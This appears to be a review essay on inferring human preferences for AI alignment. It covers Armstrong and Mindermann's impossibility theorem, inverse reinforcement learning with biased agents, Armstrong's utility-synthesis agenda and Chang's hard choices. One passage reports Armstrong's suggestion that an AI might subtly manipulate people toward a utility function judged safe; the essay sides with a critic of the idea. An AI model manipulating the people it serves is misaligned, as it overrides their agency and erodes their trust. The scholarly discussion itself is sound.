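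These results are proved, assuming a programming language that can express the constructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about rationality, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this by pointing out how much detail such a pair must contain. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating wants from mistakes without finding one.

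This support is weaker than it looks. A reasonable pair is complicated, but so is the policy. The pair's complexity counts against it only if the pair is more complicated than the shortest program for the policy. If human brains contain something like wants and something like a planner, the shortest program might include both. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as its degenerate rivals, or slightly simpler. Even then, simplicity would not rule out the pair's mirror image, because a program that picks the lowest-scoring option is no longer than one that picks the highest.

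Another weak point is that complexity depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the reasonable pair could have the one-character description "0". Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their results to languages in which their constructions have short descriptions. The restriction seems fair, since anyone who designs a language to make the right answer short must already know the right answer. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy does. Rohin Shah, who introduced a repost of Armstrong's argument, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, though he took it as a sign that other ways of favouring simple models would also fail.

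Physics also has absurd theories that fit every observation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could count against this theory, but using it does no harm because its predictions are the same. A wrong theory of a person's preferences could do harm, even if it predicted behaviour correctly, because an AI would act on those preferences. A commenter gave the example of a person who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. One explanation is that drinking coffee is a mistake and the person would rather do without it. Another is that avoiding heroin is the mistake, given how keen on it the person would become. Both can predict the same behaviour, but an AI that acted on the second would give the person heroin.

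### Ruling out the silly answers

Armstrong thought that common-sense examples could easily exclude any particular bad pair, but that a great many would remain. He was replying to a commenter on the repost, who described picking up a kitchen knife that morning and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. The commenter thought this was enough to rule out the anti-rational pairs, and that a handful of such examples would eliminate most of the dangerous ones. Armstrong thought that anyone who kept adding examples until only the right pair was left would have specified the answer themselves.

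The sandwich test also depends on the assumption that people do not want to stab themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. Almost everybody would grant this one, and it rules out the last two rows of the table, the person who hates living and the person who wants nothing. The only cases anyone seriously had in mind remain: the rational lover of life and the short-sighted person who would rather have died at a hundred.

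A commenter on the 2017 post suggested assuming only that people learn, which is a weaker assumption than that they are rational. A toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket may eat the cricket and cry. If the toddler reliably takes the cupcake by the fiftieth round, an observer can conclude that cupcakes are better.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) tested a formal version of this idea in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They first assumed only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer who treats the learner's latest choice as the best option then does almost as well as the learner. However, no method can recover the whole reward function from every such learner, so the observer learns which option is best but not by how much. The observer can also learn the size of the differences under the stronger assumption that the learner's chance of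 picking an option rises with its estimated value according to a particular formula.

The assumption that people settle on what they want after making a choice many times works for cupcakes. But a person has only one hundredth birthday, and someone who chooses death cannot try the alternative next time. The assumption also treats whatever people settle into as what they want, even though a smoker can keep smoking while wanting to quit.

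### Looking inside the head

Perhaps the observer should look at how the person decides as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix about a poker hand. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and judge from his confidence that he is likely to. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but both lead her to call.

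If Alice were a computer program, her code could distinguish between explanations that fit the same action. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Reading the code this way works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

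A scan might show that the hundred-year-old feels a surge of fear every time they consider stopping, but someone would still have to judge whether the fear distorts what they want or is part of it.

### Deciding which part is the bias

Some researchers build particular biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people who discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$. Such discounting produces the kind of reversal Strotz described. In one of their examples, a walker sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way.

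Their method finds which combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting would make the observed choices likely. They tested it on three outings by one person, who ended up at a donut shop twice and at the café once. It estimated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for the donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent, plus or minus 7 points, thought the person preferred the café.

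The method can give this result because Evans and colleagues decided beforehand that discounting is a bias and that the undiscounted values are what the person really cares about. Suppose each year of life past a hundred brings 10 units of pleasure at once and 12 units of regret a year later, with $k = 1$. On every birthday the regret counts for only 6, so the person chooses to live another year. Without discounting, each extra year is a net loss of 2, so the method would imply that this person wants to die at a hundred. Anyone who regards the discounting as part of the person's values would draw the opposite conclusion from the same choices.

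Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of a person who discounts non-exponentially doesn't, in general, contain enough information to identify the right policy, even when the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. In their example, joining a gym gives a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later gives $-16$, and the benefit one step after that gives $30$. With $k = 1$, the person initially values joining and exercising at $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$. Once they have joined, they value exercising at $-16 + 15 = -1$, so they go home. Skalse and Abate point out that there is then no single sense in which one policy is better than another.

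In a variation on the gym example, someone who foresees that they will skip the exercise never joins, even though the full plan is worth 1 when judged at the outset. They also wouldn't join if the benefit were only 20, which would make the plan worth about −2.3. An observer who sees only that the person stays at home can't tell whether the plan was a good one.

In practice the observer won't know exactly how the person plans. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of how people turn preferences into behaviour will be free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains. They call a model robust to an error if a learner using the model still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one, for instance one with the same best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*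 (2024), they find that very mild mistakes in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Learning the biases from data

An alternative is to let a machine learn the biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some were over- or underconfident. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an AI would collect if it pursued the reward function it had inferred.

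| What the algorithm starts from | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all simulated people |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People plan well, with random noise | 80% |
| A learned planner, trained first on tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| A learned planner that starts out rational and then adapts | about 85% |
| A learned planner with no such starting point | about 0% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with help from known rewards or an assumption of rationality. Without either, one version of the algorithm correctly predicted 72 per cent of a perfectly rational person's moves in new grids, compared with at most 64 per cent for the versions with help. But the reward function it inferred was nearly worthless, scoring the same 2.6 per cent for every kind of simulated person, as one would expect if the network had learned something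 like the indifferent planner and stopped using rewards.

Using neural networks to model planning also made the results less accurate. For a perfectly rational person, an exact model of planning recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned models recovered about 87 per cent. Better networks should narrow that gap, but they wouldn't remove the need for a starting assumption.

More recently, *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer gains by intervening. It studies users who choose repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. Some users misperceive a fixed share of the outcomes. Suppose an option succeeds half the time and a user mistakes 40 per cent of its failures for successes. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose option succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can do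 no better than guess which user is biased. Confirmation bias, where users dismiss bad results more readily the more they already believe in an option, is easier to detect. If the observer forces a run of failures, an unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would respond to every intervention. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user and have decided which kind is biased. Trying the test on the hundred-year-old would mean giving them several miserable years to see whether they still asked for more.

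Economists who estimate preferences from choices also need extra premises. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, they can determine the reward function exactly if they already know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation.

### What human writing can supply

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions which they did not learn from observation alone. Writers use these assumptions in novels, diaries and advice columns when they describe people who gave in, lost their nerve or finally admitted what they were after. A language model's training data includes a huge number of these descriptions, in which the writer has already separated the want from the mistake. The model can suggest that the walker in the donut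 shop gave in to temptation, although nobody programmed hyperbolic discounting into it.

The theorem still holds, because writing is behaviour and a model could in principle interpret every sentence as the work of an anti-rational author. But text gives the model many of the assumptions that the theorem shows it needs, and these are probably enough to infer what a person wants in cases like the sandwich and the knife.

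It is less clear whose assumptions these are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change the values people report. A language model trained on these conflicting judgements has no neutral answer to give, and further training may make it favour the views of whoever is asking. Biechy and colleagues note that models optimised for users' immediate approval tend to repeat what those users already assume. Such a model might tell the sixty-year-old that clinging to life is a weakness, then tell the same person forty years later that the earlier plan was youthful bravado.

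Writers disagree about this case too. Some think a person who wants one more year lacks courage, while others think a person who wants to die on schedule lacks imagination. Armstrong looked for his assumptions in the small comparisons people make in their own mental models. He calls these comparisons partial preferences.

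## Building one utility function from conflicting preferences

In *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), Armstrong proposed constructing a person's utility function from the comparisons they make in their own head, instead of assuming that a correct one already exists for an AI to discover. He wanted the function to be adequate but did not require it to be elegant, since a search for elegance might discard preferences that people really have. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches.

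Armstrong still wanted a utility function because it is stable, and in particular because it tends to survive self-modification. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he argued that inconsistent preferences make people lose value pointlessly, like the sixty-year-old who buys a commitment and later pays to escape it, and that people who gain more control over their own minds will therefore push themselves towards consistency. He would rather choose the stable end point deliberately than let preferences drift to one nobody chose.

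### From small comparisons to a total

A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, while the person's mental model holds everything else constant. Someone who wishes they were rich is comparing being rich with being poor, and probably isn't thinking about tax. Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption avoids the impossibility theorem because the theorem concerns behaviour, and mental models are inside the brain.

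The AI has to work out what each comparison is about by connecting something in the brain to something in the world. Armstrong would do this empirically, by looking for internal variables that predict external ones. He would also use a concept's associations. A preference for "natural" products makes little sense in a world full of new technology, but people often associate the word with "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", and those ideas are easier to apply there.

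At any moment a person is making only a few such comparisons, so the AI needs to know how they would answer questions they haven't considered. But questions can create preferences, and a long conversation can create extreme ones. Armstrong therefore relies on "one-step hypotheticals", which may ask the person to imagine something remote, such as being in space with their family, but can't include a long description that might sway the answer. There would be millions of these questions, most of which nobody would ever ask, so the AI would have to estimate the answers.

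Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong reduces the weight of preferences about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may stop working. He also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI records the wishes for happiness and respect. It would steer them away from the relationship if they were deluded about what it would bring.

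The AI then groups similar preferences and extends each group to cover every possible world, though only on the narrow matter it concerns. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Once the AI has put the extended preferences $U_i$ on a common scale, it adds them up using their weights $w_i$:

$$U_H = \sum_i w_i U_i.$$

Meta-preferences adjust the weights. A wish to be more generous, for example, would give generous impulses more weight. Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in an order and lets each one refer only to those below it, which prevents circular endorsement. A higher meta-preference does not always outweigh a lower preference, since a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not override a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences cannot be ordered this way. For example, the view that all simple meta-preferences should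 count for less is itself simple, so it refers to itself. Armstrong leaves such cases unsolved.

### Does a weighted sum produce a compromise?

Armstrong considers contradictions a smaller problem than they seem. He argues that people's preferences are very rarely completely opposed, so the weighted sum will naturally produce a compromise. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

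Armstrong does not apply the method to the person who wants to die at a hundred, but we can use invented numbers to show what it would do. Suppose each year of life counts +1, and the long-term wish imposes a penalty on any life longer than 100 years.

| Penalty for living past 100 | Total value of a life of $n$ years | What the sum recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 30, once | $n - 30$ | Living as long as possible, if more than 130 years are available |
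| 2 for each extra year | $200 - n$ | Dying at 100 |
| $(n-100)^2/40$ | $n - (n-100)^2/40$ | Dying at 120 |

All three penalties represent a wish not to live past a hundred, but only the last produces a compromise. Changing the weights doesn't alter this. If the long-term wish counts for half as much, the single penalty makes a longer life worthwhile from 115 years instead of 130. The yearly penalty exactly cancels the value of each extra year, so all ages from 100 upwards are equally good. With any smaller weight, the person should live as long as possible. Under the growing penalty, the best age is 140. The sum is highest at an age in between only if the penalty for each extra year is larger than for the one before.

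Armstrong later described a condition of this kind in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. He said that diminishing returns let us combine preferences that we otherwise couldn't. Most people have no settled view of how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of the answers they might give lead to a world that contains both art and people. He added that the approach doesn't really work for strictly antagonistic values.

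The altruist can satisfy both urges by acting on each separately. The two wishes about death rank lives longer than a hundred years in opposite orders, so a compromise can only adjust the number of years. Even that compromise looks poor, because at 120, say, the person has already lived longer than they wanted to and still wants another year.

The person's answers to further comparisons, such as dying at 105 against dying at 130, are supposed to determine the shape of the penalty. Few people have ever made that comparison, and Armstrong would discount answers about unfamiliar situations. How the designers fill in the curve therefore determines whether the person dies at 100 or never. Armstrong acknowledges that his method leaves many such choices open, but hopes that they won't matter much because any reasonable version should avoid disaster.

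### Asking before the philosophers arrive

Suppose the AI questions the person before they have met either Long or Kurtz. They say that at a hundred they would want another year of life, but that they would not like to live to 150. The AI records both answers. If it then asks which wish should take priority, it may create the view it is trying to record, since the person has no view on that yet.

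An afternoon with a philosopher is much longer than a one-step hypothetical, so neither Long's advice nor Kurtz's would affect the utility function. Their advice could still matter if the person held a conditional meta-preference, such as wanting to believe any long theory that convinces them. Armstrong suggests that this wish might cancel itself out, because many different theories can sound convincing, as Long's and Kurtz's can.

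This is an improvement because the scheduler no longer determines the outcome. But without a meta-preference to adjust them, the original weights do. The outcome also depends on when the person is questioned, because Armstrong's function describes a person at or around one moment. The long-term wish may outweigh the yearly one at sixty, but the reverse may be true on the hundredth birthday. Armstrong considers averaging over time, but a short period gives too much influence to passing urges, and a long one leaves more room for preferences to drift or be manipulated.

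### What the critics said

Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to extend partial preferences to new situations, but Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, doubted that an AI could do this. Dai values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Dai argued that people try to extend such concepts by doing philosophy, which we would need to understand much better before we could teach it to an AI. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was not yet up to the task, but replied that the problem belongs to the earlier step of connecting concepts to the world. Moving the problem there doesn't make it easier. For example, someone who wants another year of life has probably never considered whether a year in suspended animation would count.

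Armstrong regards underdefined values as the hardest part of the problem. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he called human values changeable, manipulable, contradictory and underdefined, and said that all but the last are relatively easy to deal with. For example, when an elected leader starts to act like a dictator, people can see this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as ordinary democratic politics, which they should endure. They have no preference about the case itself because they have never considered it. Armstrong concludes that we should avoid futures in which our moral categories start to break down.

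Another commenter accepted the need for a formal synthesis but was not convinced that it should produce a utility function. Suppose designers want a robot that accepts correction, and have a detector that scores ways of making decisions by how well they accept it. Turning those scores into a utility function over states of the world takes several conversions, and each can introduce errors. Armstrong argues that the risk of error is worth accepting because other kinds of preferences are less stable.

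Charlie Steiner pointed out that once designers have specified the method and the model of the person, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Steiner found this liberating, because the task becomes modelling people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed, and said it was one reason he writes of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one. As an outside check, he still has people judge whether the finished function would be a disaster. This could catch a function that would have the AI kill everyone. It would help less in choosing between dying at 100 and dying at 120, because the judges would have to rely on their own views about long life.

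In a longer critique, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner compared the agenda to early work on image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before large models with few hand-made parts did better. Steiner also distrusted the use of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out. A commenter replied that any highly capable AI will have to generalise well, and that such an AI could find every reasonable interpretation of someone's values, construct cases where the interpretations conflict, and ask the person about those cases. Steiner doubted that people's answers about unfamiliar cases would be reliable enough.

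Armstrong also raised the problem that people will almost inevitably reject an AI's account of what they really prefer, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggested involving them in constructing the utility function. He also suggested that, if we were confident the function was fairly safe, we might want the AI to manipulate people subtly towards it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead, and warned that those who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. The commenter seems right, because Armstrong chose one-step questions to keep the AI from shaping the person's preferences, and manipulating the person afterwards would shape them anyway.

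Rohin Shah doubted that the project was a priority, because a superintelligent AI could work out what people want and designers mainly need to make sure it is trying to help. Armstrong replied that even this is far from trivial because of the impossibility theorem. Shah answered that the theorem makes it hard to build an explicit system for learning preferences, but not for a generally capable AI to learn them. Armstrong countered that such an AI could find out what people say they want, or what they would agree to after reflection, but that "what humans want" is undefined without further assumptions. For most everyday wishes, Shah's view looks better now than it did in 2019, because language models pick up many human assumptions from text. But more intelligence wouldn't help with the hundredth birthday if the person hasn't decided which wish should take priority.

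### Leaving the choice open

If the person has not decided, a faithful description of their preferences might leave some options unranked. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues defend this possibility in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. A utility function can't represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

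Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the claim that such people must lose out. Suppose someone has no preference between A and B. A trader might get them to swap A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A. The person can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. This weakens Armstrong's argument that the pressure to avoid losses will push everyone towards a utility function, but it doesn't remove his worry about drift, since people can change their preferences without anyone exploiting them.

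Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences as products of people's values and reasons. They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. But they think an assistant that serves someone across their whole life should follow a standard of good assistance that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Presumably a good assistant would tell the person that their first conversation will settle the matter, and ask whom they want to have it with.

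Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe an AI that has complete preferences within each context but none between contexts. In the diary example, this AI would serve a follower of Long or Kurtz equally diligently, but would gain nothing by turning the person into either. That removes the incentive behind riggable learning, although the AI must still choose whom to book. They say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

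The philosopher Ruth Chang leaves the decision to people more directly. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that two values can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, she says this typically happens when each option is better in some respects and neither is at least as good as the other overall, as with a choice between being a physician and an architect. She calls these hard choices.

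Philosophers often test for such cases by slightly improving one option. Suppose neither dying at 100 nor dying at 150 seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding one pleasant weekend to the shorter life would make it better. Most people would still find the choice just as hard, so the two lives were not equal. Chang holds that in a hard choice the relation between the options never permits a coin flip, but that it does when the options can't be compared at all.

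Chang proposes building machines that recognise hard choices and hand them to people. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how this might work in recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, which decides what matters most, and that decision also shapes how the system ranks later candidates. Chang's team is also prototyping an app that would take people through their own hard choices and ask what they are prepared to commit to. The one-year project uses toy models.

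A machine can hand a hard choice to a person only if it recognises that the choice is hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to recognise hard choices, and that human involvement is not enough in many settings. *The Specification Trap* (2025) rejects weighted sums as an arbitrary way of suppressing conflicts between values, but a system that keeps its values separate must still weight them implicitly, break ties arbitrarily or ask a person every time, and asking every time doesn't scale.

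People rarely have to decide how long to live, so scale is a weak objection here. The difficulty is that the person in Armstrong's example will accept the advice of whichever philosopher they meet first. An AI that leaves the choice to the person still influences it by scheduling that meeting, unless the person can also choose the philosopher.

### From preferences to concepts

By 2022 Armstrong had left Oxford for Aligned AI, where he was working on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly when the worldview behind it breaks down. Physicists did this with inertial mass when relativity replaced Newton's theory. Armstrong's moral example is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He wrote that he saw the extrapolation of values as including almost all his previous ideas. It addresses the problem he had called hardest, that people's values are undefined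 in situations they have never met.

Armstrong explained the method in the AXRP interview with a toy case. An AI learns from pictures of smiling faces with "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with "sad" written on them. It later gains the ability to change the writing, so a picture can show a sad face and the word "happy". The AI should then notice that the expression and the writing no longer always match, and produce more than one candidate for what its reward was about. Armstrong thought that getting the right candidate on the list was harder than choosing it. He saw asking a human to choose as only a stopgap for current systems. A more capable AI might act cautiously, looking for outcomes that do reasonably well by every candidate.

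Filan asked about candidate interpretations of a person's wishes that are exact opposites. Suppose that on one interpretation, the person always wants more money in the bank. On another, they want more until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and less after that. Beyond that length, no outcome is good under both interpretations. Armstrong answered that an AI should generally ignore a reversal that nothing in the person's life suggests. The situation would be different if there were hints that their wishes might reverse, because those hints would be evidence.

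The person who wants to die at a hundred gives more than a hint of a reversal, saying outright that a longer life is good up to the hundredth birthday and bad after it. An AI following Armstrong's rule could not ignore this. But every year the person also wants to live another year, which is evidence against the reversal. A utility function with the reversal and one without it both belong on the list of candidates, and they value further life in opposite ways after that age.
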